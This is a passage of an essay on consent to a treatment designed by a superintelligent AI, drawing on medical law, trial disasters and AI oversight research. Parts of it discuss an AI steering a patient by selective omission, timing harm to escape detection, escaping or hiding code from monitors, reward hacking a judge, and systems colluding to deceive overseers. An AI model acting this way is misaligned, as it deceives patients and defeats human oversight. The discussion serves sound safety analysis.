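| She loses her sense of smell | 0.9 | 0.81 | New treatment |
| She no longer cares for her children | 0.3 | 0.27 | Standard treatment |

The summary is true in every row, but it isn't good enough for Mara, because she would refuse the new treatment if the third description were correct. The system could fix this by adding that she will love her children as much as she does now, if that is true. A patient without children might choose the new treatment in every row, and in that case the original summary would be good enough for her.

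The Korean forms fail the same test. If a form lists "liver failure" but not how serious it might be, patients can't tell from the form whether they risk a treatable problem or a fatal one. Some would accept the first risk but refuse the second.

*Montgomery* contains a similar test. To win damages, the patient had to show that she would have chosen differently if she had known about the risk. But the disclosure rule covers any risk a patient would attach significance to, even if she would go ahead anyway. She might want to know about a month of fatigue, for example, so that she can arrange time off work. A summary can therefore pass the test for Mara's choice and still leave out things her doctors ought to tell her.

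Taken literally, the test is too strict. "Your arm will be sore for a day" is consistent with a vaccine that also makes people stop loving their children. Nobody expects a nurse to rule this out, because patients already know roughly what vaccines do. It seems reasonable to ignore descriptions that a patient can safely rule out from background knowledge, or that are too improbable to affect her choice. But nobody has background knowledge about treatments like Mara's, so she can't assume that the system would have mentioned her children if there were a problem.

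The test is also too easy in one respect, because an explanation can pass it without describing the treatment. Suppose the system truthfully tells Mara, "You would accept this treatment if you fully understood it." This sentence passes because every full description consistent with it leads her to accept. Passing the test means that she will choose as she would have with full understanding, but not that she understands enough for valid consent on the more demanding theories. She would be consenting on trust.

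### Whoever simplifies also shapes the choice

To check whether a summary passes this test, someone has to know which full description is true, or at least which ones are possible, and what the patient would choose under each. Mara knows her own preferences and her doctors know some of them, but none of them knows the facts about the indescribable changes. Only the system could have enough information about both to apply the test.

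This knowledge also lets the system steer Mara. If the third row of the table is correct, she would accept the treatment if told only that she has a ninety percent chance of twenty more years, but might refuse if told that it will weaken her ties to the people closest to her, and the system could truthfully tell her either. McLellan was in the same position on a smaller scale. She knew the risk and what most of her patients would do if they heard about it, and she used both to choose what to leave out.

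This can happen without the system intending it. The system has to leave out nearly everything, and a small error in its model of Mara's preferences could make it omit the fact that would have changed her mind. For example, if it wrongly models her as caring mostly about living longer, it could give her a summary that covers only survival.

Instead of asking for a summary, Mara could protect herself a little by asking which true statement, among those she can understand, would be most likely to make her refuse. She could then ask which would be most likely to make her accept. An honest system that had misjudged her would probably reveal more this way, and a second system could look for statements the first had missed, as in proposals for debate between AI systems. But this works only for facts a human can understand.

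### Effects with no human description

The loss of a mother's love makes a good example because it is easy to describe, but for the same reason it can't be one of Mara's actual changes. A simplified description leaves out detail that the patient could have understood with enough time. If a change can't be described in human terms, there is nothing to simplify, and the system has to compare the change with something else.

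Comparisons add false information as well as leaving things out. The five-year-old who hears that babies come from a seed may conclude that they need watering, but an adult who hears this can correct it. If the system told Mara that the changes were like moving to a foreign country, she might conclude that she would miss her old life at first, make new friends and be able to go home. Any of these conclusions could be wrong, and her doctors wouldn't know which.

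A safer comparison specifies how the two things are alike. The earlier comparison with losing a foot does this, because it is only about how bad the change is by her present values. If losing a foot would reduce the value of her life to 0.85, the new treatment is still better, at 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77 against 0.6. The comparison is then good enough for her choice if nothing else about the change matters to her, though she still has no way to check it.

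A vivid comparison could also make her think she understands the change itself. People tend to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth." Allen and colleagues cite related research in which people rated their own understanding of something higher when they believed experts understood it, but only if they thought they had access to the experts' knowledge. Mara has a system that understands the changes perfectly and answers her questions at any hour, so she may be especially prone to overrating her own understanding.

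With an ordinary treatment, teach-back can expose the mistake, because a patient who tries to explain an operation soon finds out which parts she can't explain. But Mara could repeat the comparison with a lost foot word for word, and her doctor would have nothing to correct. She can still usefully explain back the limit of her knowledge, which is that the comparison covers only how much she would mind the change.

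### Training models to give answers people can check

Mara might not need to understand the changes if she could check the system's conclusion that the treatment is good for her. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) distinguishes making an answer easy to check, called legibility, from explaining how a model reached it. The researchers trained models to write legible solutions to grade-school math problems.

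Their method uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then train the prover in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier trains partly on these sneaky solutions, so it becomes harder to fool. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are eventually all correct and the verifier accepts them all (completeness), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a sneaky prover could write (soundness).

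Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people could check each solution in 45 seconds. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answers, it became more accurate, but people got slower and worse at judging its work. After the helpful prover was trained with the verifier, people could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's, and it solved many more problems than the original. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two accuracies as 60% and 80%.

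Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy, known as the "legibility tax", by dividing the work. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, keeps the answer but rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their experiment the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs got 22.3%. Kim and Lee think that model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

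Without special training, better models don't seem to become easier to check. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models parts of the written reasoning of 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weak models could then reach the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to be less useful, with a correlation of −0.39. One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate of the 12 and produced the most useful reasoning.

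In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to competition math problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is small, and these students could probably solve many of the problems themselves, so they had little need for a justification. In further tests, AI judges caught errors more easily when given information from outside the justifications, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, but not when the justifications were merely reworded.

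These results are only moderately encouraging for Mara. Kirchner and colleagues' method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. They suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the answers, though they may just have chosen poor settings. The method also needs problems with known answers, such as grade-school math, and only the system could provide the answers about the indescribable changes.

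An explanation can also pass every available check and still be wrong. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule for changing a colored grid, and the model has to apply the rule to new grids. The model solved 93 puzzles when it could give the answer directly. When it had to write a program that people could run on the examples, the best method solved 68, although the model also had fewer attempts. The researchers obtained a program that reproduced every example for 106 puzzles, but the method still failed on the new grids for at least 38 of them.

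Mara's doctors could check an explanation of her treatment against her blood tests, her scans and the month of fatigue, and it might fit all of them. They could not check it against the indescribable changes, which are like the new grids except that the researchers had the correct answers for the grids.

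## Consent given in stages

No one can explain the indescribable changes to Mara, but she might learn something about them by trying a little of the treatment. She would take a small first step, see what it did, and then decide whether to take the next one. Each "yes" would cover only one step, and her experience of the earlier steps would make up for some of the foresight she lacks. After a first dose, she could say whether she was happy with the treatment so far, much as a care home resident can say whether she is happy where she lives.

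### Staged information

Some researchers already ask for consent in stages. In *The DiReCT study*, people seeking treatment for common mental health problems could let researchers contact them, see their medical records, and offer them randomly chosen treatments in future trials. The researchers stressed that agreeing to receive these offers didn't commit anyone to a treatment.

Stages can also help when there is no time for a full discussion. In a trial involving premature births, clinicians could ask a woman in labor for a brief spoken agreement and ask for written consent later. *Clinicians’ views and experiences of offering two alternative consent pathways* reports that 14 clinicians discussed whether the spoken consent was valid. Several doubted that a woman in labor takes in the information. Four thought that speaking to her might make her consent more valid, since someone under that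 much stress may sign anything.

There is little evidence that staging improves understanding. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 methods tested in randomized trials. It grouped them into multimedia, better forms, longer discussions, quizzes with feedback, and miscellaneous methods, with no separate category for staging. Grisso and Appelbaum's patients understood more when an interviewer explained the treatment again in parts, but the repetition may have helped more than the division into parts.

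Dividing up the explanation wouldn't help Mara, because she still couldn't understand the part about the changes. She needs stages that produce new information.

### Staged doses

Drug trials have stages of this kind. In phase 1, researchers give a new drug to a few people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to see whether it is safe. In phase 2, they look for a useful dose and signs of benefit in patients, and in phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment in a much larger group.

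Phase 1 usually has its own stages, in a process called dose escalation. One group takes a low dose, and the next group takes a higher one only if the first has done well. *XG-102 administered to healthy male volunteers as a single intravenous infusion* describes a cautious example with three groups of eight men. The researchers treated one man at a time, waited at least 24 hours before treating the next, and left at least ten days between groups to review the results.

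Each man in that trial received only one dose, so the men in later groups relied on what had happened to other people. Mara would be doing the same if earlier patients had taken the new treatment. If she goes first, or if the system designs a different treatment for each patient, the stages have to take place within her own treatment.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell. Its developer, TeGenero, expected it to act mainly on the T cells that restrain the immune system, which might have made it useful against diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive it.

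The starting dose came from experiments on monkeys, which had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without harm (Breckenridge, 2006, *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*). The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times less. Another method, which starts from the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, would have set the dose at 0.005 milligrams per kilogram. A man weighing 70 kilograms would then have received 0.35 milligrams instead of 7.

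The monkeys were a poor guide because they differed from humans in a way that nobody knew about. Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016) explain that TGN1412 binds to a molecule called CD28 equally well in both species. But the T cells that caused the reaction in humans carry much less CD28 in these monkeys, so the monkeys could tolerate enormous doses. Dividing their safe dose by 500 therefore did not give a safe dose for humans, although it looked cautious.

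The experts did foresee the type of reaction that occurred. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter on TeGenero's notepaper to the ethics committee about the risk that the drug would trigger a release of cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal to each other. The letter described the risk as low but didn't rule it out. The committee asked how the researchers had calculated the volunteers' seemingly high payment, but not why they planned to dose eight men within two hours. The information sheet told the men that the doses would be staggered "for practical reasons".

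*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the trial, in which eight men received infusions ten minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m. Six received the drug and two received salt water. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. The last of the six men received the drug at about 9 a.m., so there was almost no time to stop the infusions after the first man's symptoms appeared. All six men's blood pressure fell after about four hours, and within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. The unit had sent blood samples to an outside laboratory, as planned, so it didn't have the results while the men were getting worse. All six survived, but one had dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

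If the researchers had given the drug to one man and waited until the next day, they would probably have harmed only him. They could have taken this precaution without knowing about the difference between monkeys and humans. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, it took six years to work out why the animal studies hadn't revealed the danger, but anyone at the bedside could see within hours that something had gone badly wrong.

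The Royal Statistical Society uses two imaginary researchers to show how much can be learned from a first reaction. Smith is 99% sure that a drug will harm only 1 person in 1,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will harm 80% of people. Jones is certain that it will harm 0.9% of people. Both put the first volunteer's risk at about 0.9%. If he has a bad reaction, Jones still puts the second volunteer's risk at 0.9%. Smith is now 89% sure that the drug harms 80% of people, and puts the second volunteer's risk at 71%.

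On Smith's figures, dosing six people at once would harm an average of 0.054 people. Dosing them one at a time and stopping after the first bad reaction would cut this to about 0.016. But the first volunteer's risk is 0.9% either way, because waiting protects the people dosed after him. Only a lower dose or better research beforehand would make the trial safer for him.

A new owner later tested TGN1412 again under another name. Tyrsin and colleagues, several of whom worked for that company, report that the new trial began at a thousandth of the 2006 dose and gradually raised the dose to about a fourteenth of it, or 7 micrograms per kilogram. The dangerous cytokine release didn't occur at these lower doses, which the first trial had skipped, and the volunteers on the highest of them showed signs of the intended effect.

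### One volunteer first

A British expert group investigated the trial and recommended giving higher-risk new drugs to one person at a time, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. European regulators issued their first guideline on such trials in 2007. According to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, they revised it after a healthy volunteer died in a French trial in 2016.

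The revised version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), recommends "sentinel dosing". One volunteer in each group receives the drug first, sometimes alongside one who receives a placebo. The researchers observe them long enough to see any reaction, then review the results before dosing the others. They must also set clear stopping rules in advance. In trials with healthy volunteers, one serious reaction that the drug may have caused is enough to stop dosing.

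The French trial of BIA 10-2474, which Biotrial ran in Rennes, shows that waiting is useless if nobody acts on what happens. According to the official investigation, *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d’Autume and Duhamel, 2016), one group was taking repeated doses of 50 milligrams, after an earlier group had taken 20. On January 10, a man in the 50-milligram group went to the hospital. The next morning, more than ten hours later, Biotrial's staff gave the rest of his group their sixth dose without first finding out how he was. The man died a few days later.

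The staff didn't tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask whether they still consented, although French law required both. These volunteers had agreed to the trial before anyone fell ill, and they weren't asked to decide again before their sixth dose, which was medically a new stage. The European Medicines Agency now tells sponsors to inform participants about serious reactions before any further planned dose.

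To make a new decision, people must also know that they can say no. Going by Nguyen and colleagues' figures, about a quarter of trial participants don't realize they can leave at any time. They may feel that they have already agreed to the later stages.

### What a trial stage is worth

Suppose an act has an 80% chance of gaining 20 and a 20% chance of losing 100. Doing it all at once is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4

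so it is better to do nothing, which is worth 0.

Now suppose a trial stage costs 1. If the act is harmful, the trial reveals the harm with probability q, and stopping then limits the loss to 5. The whole plan is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × [5q + 100(1 − q)] − 1 = 19q − 5

If the trial has a 90% chance of catching the harm (q = 0.9), the plan is worth 12.1. It breaks even when q is about 0.26. If q is 0, the plan is worth −5, slightly worse than acting at once, because the trial lowers the plan's value without revealing anything.

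The act is equally likely to be harmful in every version, and all the extra value comes from being able to stop in time. In the TGN1412 trial, the men received the drug one after another, ten minutes apart, but it took an hour to cause symptoms, so q, the chance of stopping in time, was close to 0 for nearly all of them.

The formula assumes that the trial never stops a beneficial act by mistake. If the trial stops a beneficial act with probability f, the plan loses the gain of 20 in those cases, and its value falls to 19q − 5 − 16f. A trial that always raises an alarm catches every harm but also stops every beneficial act, so the plan is worth −2.

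### Would stages work for Mara?

For stages to protect someone who can't foresee the consequences, four conditions have to hold:

1. Each step is reversible, or at least small enough that she could live with it.
2. Harm shows up before the next step.
3. Humans can recognize the harm when it shows up.
4. The earlier steps don't alter the values she uses to judge the later ones.

Suppose the system can divide Mara's treatment into ten monthly doses. Nothing in her case implies the changes are reversible. If stopping reduced the loss only to 80, rather than to 5, the plan would be worth 4q − 5, which is negative even if the trial caught every harm. Permanent changes might still be acceptable if each dose caused only a tenth of them, but the seventh dose might cause all of them. Mara's disease also limits how long she can experiment, since she needs to be well enough to switch to the standard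 treatment if she stops. A well-designed treatment could meet this condition, and her doctors could partly check this by seeing whether her scans and blood tests returned to normal.

Whether staged doses give early warning also depends on the treatment. TGN1412 caused symptoms within about an hour, but the man in Rennes fell ill only after several doses. The European Medicines Agency warns that a serious effect may appear a week after a dose, when researchers have already approved the next dose based on two days of data. If Mara's treatment took ten years to cause harm, all ten doses would seem safe. A drug's side effects aren't normally timed to avoid detection, but a deceptive system could design a treatment whose harm appeared only after the last dose. An honest system could look for a treatment whose effects appeared quickly.

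The third condition is the first to fail, because people can't recognize a harm they have no concept of, however small the doses and however slowly they are given. The system could try to design a treatment that met the other three.

Mara's doctors might still recognize some results of the treatment. She could become distressed, or her family could notice that she no longer wanted to see them. But doctors recognize harm partly by knowing what is normal. In the TGN1412 trial, all six men who received the drug became ill and neither of the men on placebo did. The Royal Statistical Society points out that a standard statistical test gives this pattern about a 1 in 28 probability of arising by chance, which is fairly weak evidence. Everyone was sure that the drug was responsible because healthy men almost never collapse after an infusion of saline. Nobody knows what is normal for changes that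 can't be described, so Mara's doctors couldn't tell a harmful one from a harmless one. If they stopped the trial whenever anything strange happened, they would always stop it, because strange things will happen even if the treatment is good for her. That would be worse than not starting the trial.

The fourth condition matters because Mara's own reports may be the best evidence available. Suppose each dose takes away a tenth of her love for her children, to use a change that humans can describe. Before treatment, she would have refused to lose more than a fifth of it, so by her original values she should stop after two doses. If each dose also makes the loss bother her less, she might accept all ten, and every decision would seem reasonable to her at the time. L. A. Paul's worry about experiences that change what a person cares about would apply to each small decision.

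Mara could guard against this by writing her own stopping rules before the first dose, as researchers do. She might tell her doctors to stop if she lost interest in her children, even if she no longer thought it mattered. But she could write rules only for changes she could describe.

Giving the treatment in stages might still let her validly consent to the first dose. If she had good reason to believe it could do only a little harm, she would know roughly how much she was risking, which is what Dougherty's principles seem to require. The later doses are harder to justify because, if nobody could interpret the effects of the first, she would know no more when she agreed to the second. Ten separate consents would then be no better informed than a single consent to the whole treatment.

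## Proxies who decide or judge on a person's behalf

If Mara would know no more at her tenth dose than at her first, perhaps someone else should decide for her, or at least judge the treatment on her behalf. Proxies already do this for patients who can't decide for themselves. A proxy normally understands the treatment better than the patient does. No human proxy could understand this treatment better than Mara does, but an artificial one might.

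### How proxies should decide

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law that American states can adopt, covers both relatives who step in and "agents", the adults whom patients appoint to decide for them. An agent must follow the patient's instructions. If none cover the decision, he must use what he knows of her goals and wishes to decide as she would have, which lawyers call substituted judgment. He may go by her best interests only if he can't find out what she would have wanted. Even then, he must give the most weight to what she is expressing now, such as pain during a treatment.

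*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write instructions, and that written instructions often don't cover the situation that arises. Mara's instructions couldn't cover the changes, because she has no words for them. Her best interests depend on how good or bad the changes are, which no human proxy knows.

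*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a counterfactual question, what the patient would decide if she had capacity, and the moral claim that her proxy should decide the same way. The counterfactual question is harder to answer for Mara than for a man in a coma, because his family knew him when he had capacity, but nobody has ever met a Mara with the concepts to understand the changes. Someone that different might not care about the same things, and it is unclear why that person's choice should count as Mara's. It seems better to ask what Mara would choose if she knew how good or bad the changes were by her present values.

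### Help with deciding

Some people with disabilities can make their own decisions if they have help. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they may need to use it. The UN committee that monitors the convention wants supported decision-making to replace decisions by proxies. In supported decision-making, the person chooses helpers who explain the options or help her express her choice, but she makes the decision.

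*Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* argues that the legal category of incapacity makes it easier for others to disregard what people with dementia say. It cites studies in which patients' own doctors found them incapable more often than outside researchers did.

A friend could help Mara work out how much she would risk for better odds of survival. But supporters also help people understand what will happen to them, and no friend could do that here. The superintelligence could try, but as the only one who understands the options, it would have a great deal of power over the decision, even if someone else signed the form.

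### How well proxies predict choices

Researchers usually test proxies by asking patients what they would want in imaginary situations and asking the proxies to guess their answers. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 151 scenarios, over 90% of them about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies whom the patients had chosen did no better than legally assigned next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't significantly help.

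Newer reviews give similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median accuracy of 71% in studies of scenarios involving dementia and similar conditions, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one study it covers, proxies did better after they listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew* describes evidence that conversations about end-of-life care mainly make proxies less likely to say they don't know, so some may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

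Even 68% may overstate how well proxies know what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports 76.5% agreement between 200 patients and their proxies about treatment for an imaginary stroke. Agreement was highest, at 96%, when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. On the kappa scale, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, the proxies scored only 0.18 in this scenario. They scored −0.02 when predicting whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial.

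*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that proxies try to follow their partners' wishes but can't entirely set aside their own. It suggests that some of their errors come from different attitudes to risk, so a cautious husband might refuse a gamble that Mara would take. But Mara is awake, so he can ask her. She needs a proxy who knows more about the treatment, and guessing her preferences well wouldn't give him that knowledge.

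### Preference predictors

Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could help proxies guess what treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, their values and the treatments they would want. The model would then estimate the patient's choice from the answers of people like her.

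*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that predicting a patient's wishes from the preferences of people of her age or race threatens her autonomy, because her treatment should reflect her own values. Earp and colleagues have therefore proposed a personalized predictor, a language model trained further on the patient's own digital traces, such as her social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends this idea and points out that human proxies are often inaccurate and find the job very stressful. However, few people post about treatments such as ventilators, and if a patient had written clearly about them, her family could read her posts and wouldn't need the predictor.

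Proxies seem to want help from preference predictors but don't want to give up control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies supported using predictors, but they thought that proxies should decide how to use the predictions. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. The debate is still largely about principle. Researchers could test whether a language model predicts a patient's wishes better than her husband does by repeating the studies of human proxies with the model answering in his place.

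A survey couldn't measure what people like Mara think of the indescribable changes, because nobody has formed a view of them. A personalized predictor might still be useful if her values began to change during treatment. If it were trained before the first dose, it could predict what she would have said before her values changed, at least about the changes that humans can describe.

### A panel of experts

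Suppose the hospital asks five experts to vote on whether Mara should have the new treatment. If each is right 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If each is only guessing, the majority will be right 50% of the time, even on a panel of 501.

A panel is therefore useful only for questions its members can answer better than chance. They can check whether the trials behind the survival figures were sound, and they may catch a mistake that Mara's own doctor missed, but they can't judge the changes better than chance. They could reasonably advise her to refuse if the ordinary evidence was bad, but if it was good, they would be no better able to decide than Mara.

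### An AI that works for Mara

A second AI system, loyal only to Mara, might understand both the changes and what she cares about. Under the Uniform Law Commission's act, only an adult human can be an agent, and an agent can decide only after someone has found that the patient lacks capacity. But according to the official comments, a capable patient may tell her doctors to give whatever care her agent thinks best. Mara could likewise tell her doctors to follow her AI's advice, and the decision would legally be hers.

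With an AI as her agent, Mara would no longer have to judge the changes, but she would have to judge whether the AI was loyal and good at its job. An agent has a fiduciary duty to the patient, and a court can usually tell when a human agent has stolen from or ignored the patient. Mara would have the same kinds of evidence for trusting the AI as for trusting any expert, with the same gaps.

An AI simple enough for humans to vet may be too weak to detect deception by a superintelligence, and any AI capable of that may be too hard for them to vet. One response is a chain in which humans vet a slightly stronger system, which vets a stronger one, and so on.

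*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well such chains would work. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a usually more capable "Houdini". In one, the Guard looked for malicious code that Houdini had hidden in a program. In another, Houdini tried to escape from a fictional AI company. The other two were the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a killer among them, and debate, with the Guard as judge.

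The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If Houdini's rating in a game is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so it is 50% when they are equal and about 9% when Houdini is 400 points ahead. A 400-point lead in *general* ability can mean a larger or smaller lead in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues estimated how skill at each game grows with general ability. They then calculated the chance that a chain with the best number of steps would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

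| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden code | 10.0% |
| Escape | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the stronger system improves. Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

Every step in a chain has to succeed, so if each of four steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only about 66% of the time. The figures from these games are a reason to doubt that a weaker loyal AI could reliably protect Mara from a much stronger dishonest one. They aren't forecasts, because the games are much simpler than judging a medical treatment and the models were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be.

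### Two systems and a human judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that humans could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having them argue against each other. A typical debate goes like this:

1. Someone asks a question with two possible answers, such as whether the new treatment is better for Mara than the standard one.
2. Two equally capable systems each defend one of the answers.
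3. Each system reads the other's arguments and tries to show what is wrong with them.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human reads the transcript and picks an answer.

The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. The judge also doesn't have to follow the whole argument. If one system presents a calculation with a million steps, the other can dispute a single step, and the judge has to check only that one.

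*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the theoretical result behind this. If both systems play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, quick calculations) can use debate to answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take. Computer scientists believe this class goes far beyond what the judge could solve alone.

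Real systems don't debate perfectly. A dishonest system might divide a false claim into so many plausible parts that its opponent can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate meant to prevent this, in which one system breaks a problem into simpler claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

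### Does debate help judges?

Some of the best early results came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges had to answer questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% when a single model argued for one answer, and 60% with no help. More persuasive models made AI judges more accurate when two of them debated, but less accurate when one advised alone. This is a good reason for Mara not to rely only on the system that designed her treatment.

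But the answers were only opaque to these judges, who could have worked them out for themselves if they had read the story.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Its 507 human participants judged claims about developments in science and technology outside their expertise, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

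Reading a debate clearly helped these people, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. One likely reason they did worse than Khan and colleagues' judges is that they had no verified quotations to rely on. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves and didn't have experts check them, which may also have affected the scores.

A weaker AI can't simply take over as judge. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain when AI judges benefit. One model solved a programming problem or puzzle, and another wrote a critique accepting or rejecting the solution, with reasons. The critique improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic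 was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of argument hardly improved the verdicts.

People may also use debate to train systems, which gives the systems a reason to learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on math problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training with a critic largely prevented this, but the researchers warn that without constraints, the critic may learn to fool the judge instead.

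### What a judge could decide for Mara

Debate could help with some things that no human can understand as a whole, such as Yampolskiy's huge decision tree. If two systems disagreed about what the tree does, they could narrow the dispute to a single line that a human could check. Part of Mara's treatment may be incomprehensible only because, like the tree, it is too long and complicated.

A debate could also expose a misleading summary, since a rival could point out what the system that designed the treatment had left out. If humans can describe the omission, the judge would understand the objection, but he would still need a way to check whether it was true.

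But suppose the rival says one of the indescribable changes is bad by Mara's own values, and the designer says it is good. If they can't break this disagreement down into claims a human can check, the judge has only two confident assertions to choose between. He might pick the more persuasive system, and both would be extremely persuasive. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case he might never hear the objection.

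### Competence to appoint a proxy

Somebody has to authorize whichever proxy Mara uses. If she isn't competent to choose the treatment, she may not be competent to choose an AI that will choose it for her. She could ask another proxy to pick the AI, but then she would have to choose that proxy.

The law on health-care agents offers a way to stop this regress, because it often requires less understanding to appoint an agent than to choose a treatment. Under the Uniform Law Commission's act, a patient who chooses a treatment must understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits. To appoint an agent, she must recognize who the agent is and understand the general nature of their relationship. Utah adopted this test in a law that took effect in January 2026. New York presumes that every adult is competent to appoint an agent unless a court has decided otherwise, and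 a legal center quoted by the Spectrum Institute says that a person with dementia needs only a "moment of clarity."

Many people who can't consent to research can still appoint a proxy to decide about it for them. In a study reported by MDedge, Kim and colleagues interviewed 188 people with Alzheimer's disease, and five psychiatrists judged what each could decide. Of the 157 who couldn't consent to a high-risk drug trial, 86 could appoint a proxy, as could 40 of the 106 who couldn't consent even to a low-risk trial.

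Writers disagree about how much less capacity a patient should need to appoint a proxy. According to *Reconsidering capacity to appoint a healthcare proxy*, most agree that appointment needs a different standard, but not on what that standard should be. A standard that is too low may let patients appoint the wrong person, and one that is too high may prevent them from appointing the right one.

Mara would easily pass the test in the act, because she knows which AI she is appointing and what it will do for her. The test can be this easy because patients usually know their agents well. A woman with dementia may not understand chemotherapy, but she has known her daughter for forty years. Her daughter can understand it, and a doctor or judge would probably notice if the daughter made a terrible choice. Mara has no comparable history with her AI, and nobody could tell whether it had chosen well.

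Choosing a proxy takes less understanding of the treatment but more knowledge of the proxy. Mara lacks much of that knowledge, but this doesn't make her incompetent to appoint her AI. She can understand that she would be relying on something that might be wrong about a treatment she can't undo, and she can decide whether that is better than a 40% chance of death. The regress therefore seems to be mainly a problem about her evidence, since she may be able to choose a proxy and still have little reason to think she has chosen a good one.

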